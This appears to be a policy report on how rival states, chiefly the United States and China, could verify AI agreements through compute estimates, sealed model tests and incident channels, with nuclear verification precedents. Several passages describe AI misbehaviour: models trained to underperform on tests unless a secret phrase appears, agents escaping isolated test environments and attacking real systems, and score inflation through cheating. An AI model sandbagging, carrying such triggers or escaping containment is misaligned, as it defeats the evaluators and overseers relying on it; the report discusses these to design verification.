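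A detailed leak can still leave important questions open. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's chips. The transcript does not settle what DeepSeek could realistically have done with the resources he described, so the article examines that question. It also examines whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as Meituan claims.

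*Procurement records* are better for setting an upper limit on a whole country's computing power than for describing one laboratory. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers can identify which company owns 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, and could probably trace many of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, more than twice as many as Colossus 2 holds in the example. They are unlikely to all be in one hidden building, but this evidence cannot rule out a large secret cluster.

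Limits on chip production can narrow the estimate. Huawei depends on scarce high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Importing chips can raise the limit on China's computing power much faster than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

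*Staff who change employers* know which training methods worked, so they can reduce uncertainty about b, which satellites cannot measure. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a state that recruits them to learn about a rival also improves its own models. Military laboratories can restrict where their staff go, so this source is least useful for the models that governments fear most.

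*Copying outputs* works only on models that a state can query. The state might ask a rival's public model thousands of questions about rerouting cargo, train its own model on the answers and test the copy. The test would show at least how much a model can learn from those answers, but nothing about the army's version, which has no public interface. Copying also makes estimates based on computation less reliable, because a laboratory that trains its model on another model's outputs may need far fewer chips than its model's capability suggests.

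### A limit on capability or on computing power

Suppose two states agree not to train any model above 3.1 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and one estimates from satellite images that the other's private model is at 3.0. Given the uncertainty about computation alone, the true value could be anywhere from about 2.8 to 3.2, so the first state cannot tell whether its rival is complying. It will often accuse a compliant rival if it makes an accusation whenever the top of the range is above 3.1, but if it waits until the whole range is above 3.1, the rival could exceed the limit by a wide margin before being accused.

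A limit on each site's computing power would be easier to check than a limit on a single training run. If the states agreed to keep every site below the equivalent of 2 million H100s, Colossus 2 would be within the limit even on the high estimate of 1.60 million. A limit on a training run would be harder to check from outside because of the factor of 8, unless the owner admitted inspectors or sensors.

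As methods improve, a computing limit that stops developers from reaching a dangerous capability this year may not stop them next year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must cover more and more computing hardware over time, or start with a large share of it. How much more depends on the efficiency gain. If efficiency tripled in a year, a developer would still need the equivalent of 190,000 H100s to repeat the run in the example. *How to Catch a GPU* considers even a site half that size difficult to conceal. If efficiency rose 60-fold, 9,500 would be enough, and a state could hide a site of that size more easily. Fine-tuning an existing model would require even fewer H100s.

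States could lower the limit every year, but they would have to agree on a rate. A state with better methods might prefer a slow schedule, because it could keep improving its models within the limit while its rival reached it. The states would also have to guess how fast efficiency was improving. If they cut the limit threefold and the efficiency gain turned out to be 60-fold, developers could legally use 20 times as much computation as they needed to reach the capability the agreement was meant to prevent.

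## Whether rivals can assess models together without giving away secrets

A state can estimate the capabilities of a rival's model only roughly from satellite images and chip counts. The rival could narrow the range of possibilities within days by letting the state test the model, as Hickey proposes in a digital version of Open Skies. But both sides have to contribute something to a test, and each contribution reveals information the other could use.

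### What each side brings and what it gives away

In the launcher example, states A and B agreed that neither army would use a model that could find more than 60 percent of the mobile missile launchers in a set of satellite images. A could test a model from one of B's companies because anyone could download it. Suppose B's army also has a private model, and A asks to test it too.

| Contribution | Who brings it | What the other side could learn |
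|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | B | With the weights, A has a working copy. With only an interface, A can find weaknesses and train its own model on the answers |
| Test questions | A | Which sites and hiding methods A worries about |
| Fine-tuning data | A | What A's launchers look like and how good A's cameras are |
| Elicitation methods | A | Prompts and training techniques that would improve B's own models |
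| Results | Both | A learns how well its launchers are hidden, and B learns where its model fails |

The test questions may reveal more than A expects. If 300 of A's 400 test images show launchers under trees and none shows a launcher near a tunnel, B's analysts may conclude that A hides its launchers in forests. Questions about one family of viruses would suggest that the tester fears an attack with those viruses or is studying them itself.

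B could also use the questions to distort the test results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Such leaks usually raise a model's score, but under an arms-control limit, B would want a low score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that a developer who knew the questions could train its model to underperform on them.

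### Joint testing among friendly states

Friendly governments have tested models together since 2024, but with limited sharing. The American and British AI safety institutes (the American one is now CAISI) examined two models before release that year, as described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on the Anthropic model and then shared results. Each could therefore keep its test questions to itself. The models belonged to companies about to sell them, so neither government exposed a model of its own.

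An international network of such institutes has gone further in designing tests together. The United States, Britain and Singapore led its first exercise in November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes that exercise as a proof of concept. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The list does not include the United States or China.

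The same nine took part in the third exercise, which tested AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Britain led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods in detail.

For Singapore's part of the exercise, the participants assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from public datasets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. The participants translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In one task, a user asks the agent to find a fake passport. In another, the agent has to post tweets from a file, but one tweet contains a password. The tools only imitated real ones, so an agent's mistakes could do no harm.

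Two models acted as agents, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then checked the verdicts. Seah and colleagues measure disagreement as follows:

discrepancy rate = tasks on which the person and the judging model disagree / tasks that the person could classify

Two features of the method could make this rate misleadingly low. The people could see the models' verdicts while forming their own. The formula also leaves out tasks that people found impossible to classify, and governments might argue about those most. Disagreements began before the testing, when the participants had to discuss which parts of the tools' code to translate.

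Rivals would have to agree on more than these nine governments did. The participants mostly used public tasks and were more interested in how to test models than in what the models could do, so they avoided most of the secrets that A and B would have to protect.

### Which technical work rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They assess four kinds of safety work against these risks.

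| Kind of work | Example | A main risk | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Confirming how much computation a training run used | A rival plants a hidden flaw in the shared tools | Higher |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | States bend the rules to their own advantage | Higher |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A rival misuses it or tampers with it | Lower |
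| Evaluations | A joint test of hacking ability | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model | Lower |

Evaluations are rated lower largely because of elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which substantially improved results on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions for some reasoning models. A state that shares such a technique may improve its rival's military models. A numerical test of a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a score to aim for.

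Within each kind of work, some topics are safer than others. Rivals could compare how often their models produce false or biased statements without discussing weapons. They could also share testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, both of which the network used in its first exercise. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden flaws by developing verification tools in public and paying people who find weaknesses.

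Sharing a safety method with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on reasoning about each kind of work and did not weigh the benefits. They also don't advise against cooperating on evaluations. But A's test of B's launcher-finding model would be about the hardest case in their scheme, because it would combine a military subject, secret data and elicitation.

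### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over nuclear tests, and they settled it by trying out the measuring methods together. Their 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to check. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, which measures an explosion's shock wave from close by, while the Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that successive American presidents had doubted whether distant instruments could show if a Soviet test was over the limit.

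In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured one nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The planned yields were 100 to 150 kilotons. The Nevada test cost $25 million and its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Soviets invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk.

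The resulting rules, in the protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1974), covered explosions planned above 50 kilotons. Visitors from the rival state could put sensors in a separate hole, about 11 metres from the one that held the bomb. They installed and operated their own equipment while the host's staff watched. They also had to give the host copies of their survey data and explain their recording format, so that the host could read any digital recordings. The visitors thus had reason to trust the measurements, and the host could see what data they were taking home.

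After the second explosion, the White House declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House was not neutral, since CORRTEX was the American choice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with the treaty's ratification in 1990, but their separate effect is hard to judge because improved relations under Gorbachev had made them possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

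A and B would find a joint model test harder to arrange than the superpowers' joint measurement of a nuclear explosion, because a model's score depends on the tester's methods and the owner can change the model after the test. Both superpowers could measure the same explosion, and its yield could not change afterwards. Their sensors recorded the shock wave in the rock, so the visitors did not need to see inside the bomb.

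### Information barriers

Inspectors who want to confirm that a container holds a nuclear weapon need to measure its radiation, but any useful reading is classified. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* describes a solution from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The detectors and a computer sit behind a barrier. The computer compares each reading with an agreed threshold, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and inspectors see only a green light if the object matches the owner's declaration or a red light if it does not.

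Inspectors also need a reason to believe the equipment's result. The MacArthur system has an unclassified design that both sides can study, and its barrier combines several simple protections so that no single failure releases a secret. It also has an open mode, which shows inspectors the full readings from unclassified material before the barrier is closed to measure the weapon.

American scientists demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation. They measured two known samples in open mode and then a weapon component behind the barrier. The Russians then chose one of the known samples, and the Americans measured it again to show that the machine still gave the right answers. The threshold for plutonium was 500 grams. The United States had already said publicly that every American weapon core containing plutonium has at least that much, so the green light revealed nothing new.

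A Princeton group has developed a version in which the detectors start with the complement of the reading a real warhead would give. As R&D World explains, a genuine warhead's reading cancels this out, so the detectors never show an image of its design.

Governments have been slow to rely on such methods. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that confidentiality concerns have historically hindered the verification of individual warheads.

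### Sealed tests of AI models

The closest AI counterpart to an information barrier is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a report listing digital fingerprints of the software it is running. Both sides can check this report before they send anything. The developer then loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and only the agreed results leave the enclave.

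The UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried assessing a model together without giving away secrets in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the test took under two hours. It used an old public model, GPT-2, and a few public questions about biology, so neither side had a real secret at stake.

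Trask and colleagues, half of them at Google, later ran a test with real secrets. They evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, an industry group, and on a private set about harmful content that Singapore's AI Safety Institute had prepared. The test kept both the model's weights and the questions secret.

These trials show that the method works between organisations that already cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls secure methods for basic evaluations "nearly solved in theory", but doubts that existing hardware is secure enough for states to rely on. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection would fail if the chip maker and the company running the computer colluded. They name processors from Intel and AMD and used a chip from Nvidia, all American companies. A Chinese military laboratory is unlikely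 to trust an American manufacturer's assurances enough to load its best model onto such a machine.

### A design for two rivals

A and B could combine sealed testing with the two nuclear precedents. In the following design, all the numbers are invented.

1. *They agree on one yes-or-no question.* Does B's private model find more than 45 percent of the launchers after a fixed amount of fine-tuning? A is afraid of a model that finds 60 percent, but wants a margin because B's army has more images.
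2. *They set a fine-tuning budget.* A may use 1,000 labelled images and eight chips for a week. The further training of the 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION model took about as much computing.
3. *They commit to their files.* B hands over a digital fingerprint of its model, and A hands over fingerprints of its training and test images. Neither can then swap a file unnoticed. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* combines American and Russian formulas for making fingerprints. A and B could likewise combine their own, so that neither has to rely on the other's mathematics.
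4. *They prepare the training program.* B supplies a mock model that accepts the same inputs as the real one, and A's engineers write their program for it. B checks that the program cannot copy the model. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. *They set up a neutral site.* In a third country, officials from both states buy several identical computers, choose some at random to take apart, and guard the rest in a room with no network connection. They rely on walls and guards as well as on the chip maker.
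6. *They check the machine in open mode.* It fine-tunes a public model on public images, and both sides compare the full score with the one they got at home. The machine then fine-tunes the public model on A's training images, tests it on A's secret test images, and reports only whether the score is within five points of the first. This gives B some assurance that A has not chosen absurdly easy images.
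7. *They run the sealed test.* The machine fine-tunes B's model and shows it 400 images, each with one launcher. A red light means that the model found more than 180 launchers, and a green light means that it found 180 or fewer.
8. *They destroy the computers* while both sides watch.

Some results would be wrong by chance. If B's fine-tuned model would find 40 percent of launchers in the long run, the light would wrongly turn red about 2 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the light would wrongly turn green about 3 percent of the time. But a model at 44 percent, just within the limit, would fail about one time in three. More test images would reduce these errors but would also put more of A's secrets in the room.

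A would learn little about B's model from a single yes or no, but it could learn a lot from repeated tests. If A could choose a new threshold each time, five tests would locate the score to within about three percentage points. If it could test forest images one day and desert images the next, it would learn where the model is weak. The agreement would have to fix both the threshold and the number of tests.

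Even one answer can be dangerous, because B's army would learn from a red light that 1,000 images are enough to train its model to find A's launchers. Measuring an explosion's yield in 1988 gave neither superpower a comparable military advantage.

A green light might also reassure A too much. Suppose the model finds 45 percent after training on 1,000 images, and B's army has 100,000. The army's version would find about 55 percent at the slower rate of improvement in the launcher example, but about 69 percent at the faster rate, well above the level A fears. To reduce this risk, the machine could estimate the rate from smaller training runs and turn red if the projected score passed 60 percent. A would never see the intermediate scores, but it would still have to guess how many images B has.

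### The model that the army actually uses

The sealed test covers only the model that B brings, which could be weaker than the one its army runs. The fingerprint proves that B did not change the file between the agreement and the test, but not that the army runs that file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the same problem for tests in a data centre that both sides trust. Beers and Toner mention safeguards against swapping an audited model for another, but only as a future possibility.

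*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way for users of public services to check that they are dealing with a model that passed its tests. Its prototype, which used a Llama model, publishes the test results in a register for users to check against. A bank's customers might do this, but a rival government could not rely on the same method for military models, because the users would be soldiers, who would not tell it that their software had failed the check.

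One state's inspectors could choose a rival's military computer at short notice and ask to copy a model from it for testing, much as INF Treaty inspectors made surprise visits to missile sites. The rival would then have to admit foreigners to working command posts, where they might learn much more than the test was meant to reveal.

B could also bring the right model but train it beforehand to perform badly. B would not need the exact questions, because it would know the test was about launchers. For instance, it might train the model to overlook launchers unless a prompt contained a secret phrase. Fine-tuning in the sealed machine might undo some of this training, just as OpenAI's researchers removed a model's refusals by training it further. But A's engineers would be working on an unfamiliar model with settings they had chosen for a mock version, and B would have no reason to correct their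 mistakes.

Even if B were honest about everything, its army could retrain the model the day after the test. The new version would have a different fingerprint, and nobody outside B would know how well it performed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests proving that a developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training. That might work on monitored chips, but B's army could retrain the model on a few unmonitored ones.

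Because the test includes a fine-tuning budget, its result stays useful somewhat longer than the result of testing a single file. The result shows roughly what performance anyone could get from B's model with 1,000 images and a week of computing, so it would still be useful if the army retrained the same model on a similar amount of data. It would stop being useful once the army collected many more images or adopted a better model.

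### What rivals could gain by sharing test methods

A and B could learn something useful without using a secret model if each tested the same open-weight model at home and they then compared results, as the American and British institutes did with Anthropic's model. This would be closer to the Joint Verification Experiment than the sealed test is, because both sides would measure the same object to find out how far they could trust the measurements.

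A and B could begin by agreeing on rules for reporting a test, such as how many attempts a model gets, what software surrounds it, and whether cheating counts as a success. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 20 solely because they counted cheating differently. A and B could also agree on which cases to leave for people to decide, and translate the questions together so that a model does not pass in English and fail in Mandarin because of a bad translation. Most of this falls under the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe to share. So would much of what the United States and China might cover in their planned exchange of testing practices.

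The next step could be a fine-tuning exercise with public data. Both sides would get the same model, the same 1,000 satellite images of lorries and the same computing budget. Each would report its best score but could keep its methods secret. If A's engineers reached 52 percent and B's reached 58, both governments would know that a difference in skill can change a score by at least six points. Any limit on military models would need a margin at least that large.

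## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2023

Since 2023, American and Chinese presidents have agreed to hold talks on AI, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and to set up a channel for emergencies. None of the agreements they have announced limits the AI either country may build or lets one country inspect the other's models.

### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The Chinese account, in CGTN Japanese's *中米首脳会談 両国首脳 軍ハイレベル対話再開やAI関連の政府間対話の推進などで合意*, lists the talks alongside cooperation on illegal drugs, student exchanges and extra flights. The White House added that the talks should address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. China also agreed to resume high-level military talks, which it had broken off in August 2022 after US House Speaker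 Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Two technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over those restrictions, so the delegations had little to bargain over. The two governments announced no second round of talks before Biden left office.

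The presidents went further in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point. The presidents also said that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

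Robert Daly, who directed the Wilson Center's institute on China and the United States, told CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi* that this was the first nuclear agreement of any kind between the two countries. China had long resisted nuclear arms talks, and official contacts on the subject had stalled. But the commitment required little of either side, because neither government had shown any wish to let software launch its missiles. Neither could confirm that the other was keeping its word.

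### The incidents of 2026

Interest in talks revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, then its most capable model. But AI did not feature prominently in the results of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing that May. The Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal* lists what the White House said the visit achieved, including agreements on trade, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but nothing on AI.

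Over the next few months, American companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI said its agents had also probed American government websites.

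No government ordered these intrusions, but if the targets had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have found that hard to believe. Li Yan heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, she cites models that escape their test environments and find security flaws by themselves as a reason for the two countries to talk.

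### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. In the preparatory meetings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Both governments then announced an AI communication channel and a dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives the Chinese foreign ministry's version.

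| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on AI |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

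The two versions are almost identical except for what they call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and he uses the term for AI in general. The difference would matter only if one government later argued that an incident fell outside the agreement because it involved an ordinary model.

China also announced two things that the White House passage on AI does not mention. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* cites the Chinese statement as saying that the two countries will sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Foreign Minister Wang Yi also said the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

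It is unclear what the dialogue will consist of. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' own meeting in November. If that is right, the White House had not promised a separate session where specialists could compare tests or discuss incidents.

### How the channel might handle an incident

Suppose an American company is testing hacking agents one night, and one escapes onto the internet. It breaks into the computers of a freight railway in northern China and changes the schedules. The Chinese army also uses the railway, and by the next morning several wagons of ammunition are in the wrong yard. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers.

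The two governments would first have to decide whether this incident was serious enough for the channel. InfoCom notes that they have not said which incidents would justify using it or when it will start operating. A few misplaced wagons may not qualify if the threshold is deaths or major damage, but the channel could be in constant use if every intrusion counts.

The American government might also not know that it had anything to report. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If someone had interfered with an army's ammunition, a week would be a long time for the army not to know who was responsible.

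The company might find the fault within hours and tell Washington, but the announcements do not say who would then make or answer the call to China. A Chinese diplomat could pass on a message at once but might not understand the technical explanation, and an engineer who understood it might have no authority to tell the army to stand down. The channel's staff would need to be able to reach both kinds of people on a Saturday morning.

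The content of the call is also unsettled. As with the call about the ammunition trains, a bare assurance would not be enough. A list of the servers the agent used and a promise that its traffic will stop by noon would help, because Chinese engineers could check both. The full test records would be even more convincing, but they might also show how the agent got in, which would help anyone planning to attack another railway.

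During the follow-up, China would want to know whether the company had deleted every copy of the agent, and the United States would want assurance that China would not retaliate. The September announcements do not provide for an investigation or a report.

A Chinese open-weight model would raise another difficulty. A criminal in a third country could download one, fine-tune it for extortion and use it to attack an American hospital. Washington might call Beijing because the model is Chinese. The Chinese government could truthfully reply that it knew nothing about the attack, and the developer would have no record of how the criminal had used or changed the model.

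Even a well-designed channel fails if one side refuses to talk. In February 2023, just after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from the Pentagon about it. American officials had wanted to talk because relations were tense, but the Chinese defence ministry later said that by shooting down the balloon, the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

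Calls could also go unanswered in the railway incident, since it would begin with what looked like an American attack. Regular test calls would show whether the line worked and make contact more routine, but they would not stop a government from refusing to answer in protest.

There is some evidence that contacts can now survive a dispute. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The presidents met anyway, but this was a milder test than the balloon incident because it involved no military action and both governments wanted the summit to succeed.

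### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such a commitment would be far broader than the one made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons.

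The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports no agreement between the two presidents on AI. According to the account, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, and the statement does not mention military decisions. The only agreement in the account is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

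Xi had also said almost the same thing two months earlier, at the White House in September, when he called for AI development to be "always under human control" (The Korea Times, *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump*, 2026). The Chinese text from Shenzhen is therefore not evidence of a new commitment.

Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* reported that the White House had issued no account of the meeting on 19 November. A White House account on X later posted a clip of Bessent's interview. The Epoch Times asked the White House about the agreement but had received no answer by the time of Frudd's report, *Bessent* (2026).

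Trump's own descriptions were less specific. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and at a press conference the next day he spoke of "joint guardrails". He did not mention military decisions in any of these remarks.

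The leaders issued one joint text in Shenzhen, with Vladimir Putin. It reaffirms that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). In *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, Ozimek (2026) found that the three governments' published versions differ mainly in the order of the names.

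Bessent may still be right. *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, from the Taiwanese site United Daily News, lists him among the officials at the meeting, and governments often leave parts of a conversation out of their public accounts. But he may also have turned Xi's general remark about human control into something more definite. Oddly, the officials the article lists on both sides include finance and foreign ministers but no defence minister. For now, the commitment on military decisions is one American minister's claim, whereas the Lima commitment appears in both governments' own documents.

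Even if China confirmed Bessent's wording, it would be unclear which military uses of AI it ruled out. In the same interview, he said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If the army's logistics model sent forty ammunition trains towards the border by itself, it would break a rule about "any military decisions" but might not break one about launching major operations, even though the trains could alarm a neighbour more than many small attacks would.

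"Involved" is also weaker than the Lima statement's "human control". An officer with ten seconds to approve each of the model's orders is involved in all of them but may not understand any. The rule would probably allow armed forces to use far more AI than they do now. Frudd reports that on 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

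### What the commitments reveal about a rival's model

Of the three unknowns about a rival's model, the commitments so far deal mostly with its owner's intentions.

| Commitment | Present capability | Capability after adaptation | Owner's intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Little | None | Some, about each side's priorities |
| Nuclear statement, Lima, 2024 | None | None | A little, about nuclear launches only |
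| Dialogue, September 2026 | Some, if officials discuss test results | Little | Some |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Some, about how models fail | Little | Most useful here, during an incident |
| Planned military memorandum, September 2026 | None | None | Some, during a crisis |
| Human involvement, Shenzhen, as Bessent reports it | None | None | A little, since nobody can check it |

The channel might accidentally reveal a little about adaptation. If a fine-tuned military model caused an incident and its owner explained what had gone wrong, the rival would learn that the model existed and roughly what it was for. But a government would have a strong reason to leave those details out, and the intrusions that companies disclosed in 2026 involved the companies' own models.

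The commitments about human control are rules about conduct, so they apply to a fine-tuned model as much as to the original. This advantage may explain why the two presidents could agree on one in Lima after specialists had made so little progress in Geneva.

### Chinese suspicion and the American lead

Both governments have reasons to avoid limits on the models themselves. Many Chinese officials and scholars suspect that an American proposal for shared limits would keep China in second place. Wang Yi said in September that a fair relationship means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). After Shenzhen, Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage (*Trump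 speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

American policy gives them grounds for this suspicion. Bessent described the tighter chip controls in the same interview as the agreement on military decisions, and said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy was the second-tier H200. To Beijing, an American request for restraint can look like another way to slow China down. Inspections would add to the worry, because an inspector listing the chips in a Chinese data centre might discover which ones had arrived despite the export controls.

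American officials worry that an agreement would give up a lead that protects the country. Trump said in September that China wanted to stop American progress, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead because their models provide the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. If the United States slowed down and China secretly did not, the United States could lose that protection before detecting the violation. This objection is serious as long as nobody can verify how a state trains or fine-tunes its models.

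The American lead may be smaller than Trump believes. He put it at a year or more, perhaps two, whereas CAISI and Epoch AI estimate it at about seven or eight months. Trump could be right if American companies' unreleased models are further ahead, but Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too.

A limit could keep China behind or make the United States lose its lead, depending on how the two governments design it. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries would keep improving at the same pace without a limit.

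| Limit | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| Each country stops at its current level | The gap stays the same for as long as the agreement lasts |
| Neither country may pass today's best American model | China catches up after seven months |
| Neither country may pass the level the United States will reach in a year | The United States stops after 12 months and China catches up after 19 |

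Chinese officials have good reason to reject the first limit, and American officials have good reason to reject the second. The third would let both countries keep developing for a while, but each would have to trust the other to stop at the limit. If the United States also tightened its chip controls, China might take much longer than 19 months to reach the limit, and the third option would start to resemble the first.

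Li describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, although both would be safer if both stopped. She writes that neither country will pause alone because each fears losing the initiative in computing, military AI and industry standards. Wang has said that countries should embrace new technology but fit brakes before setting off. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

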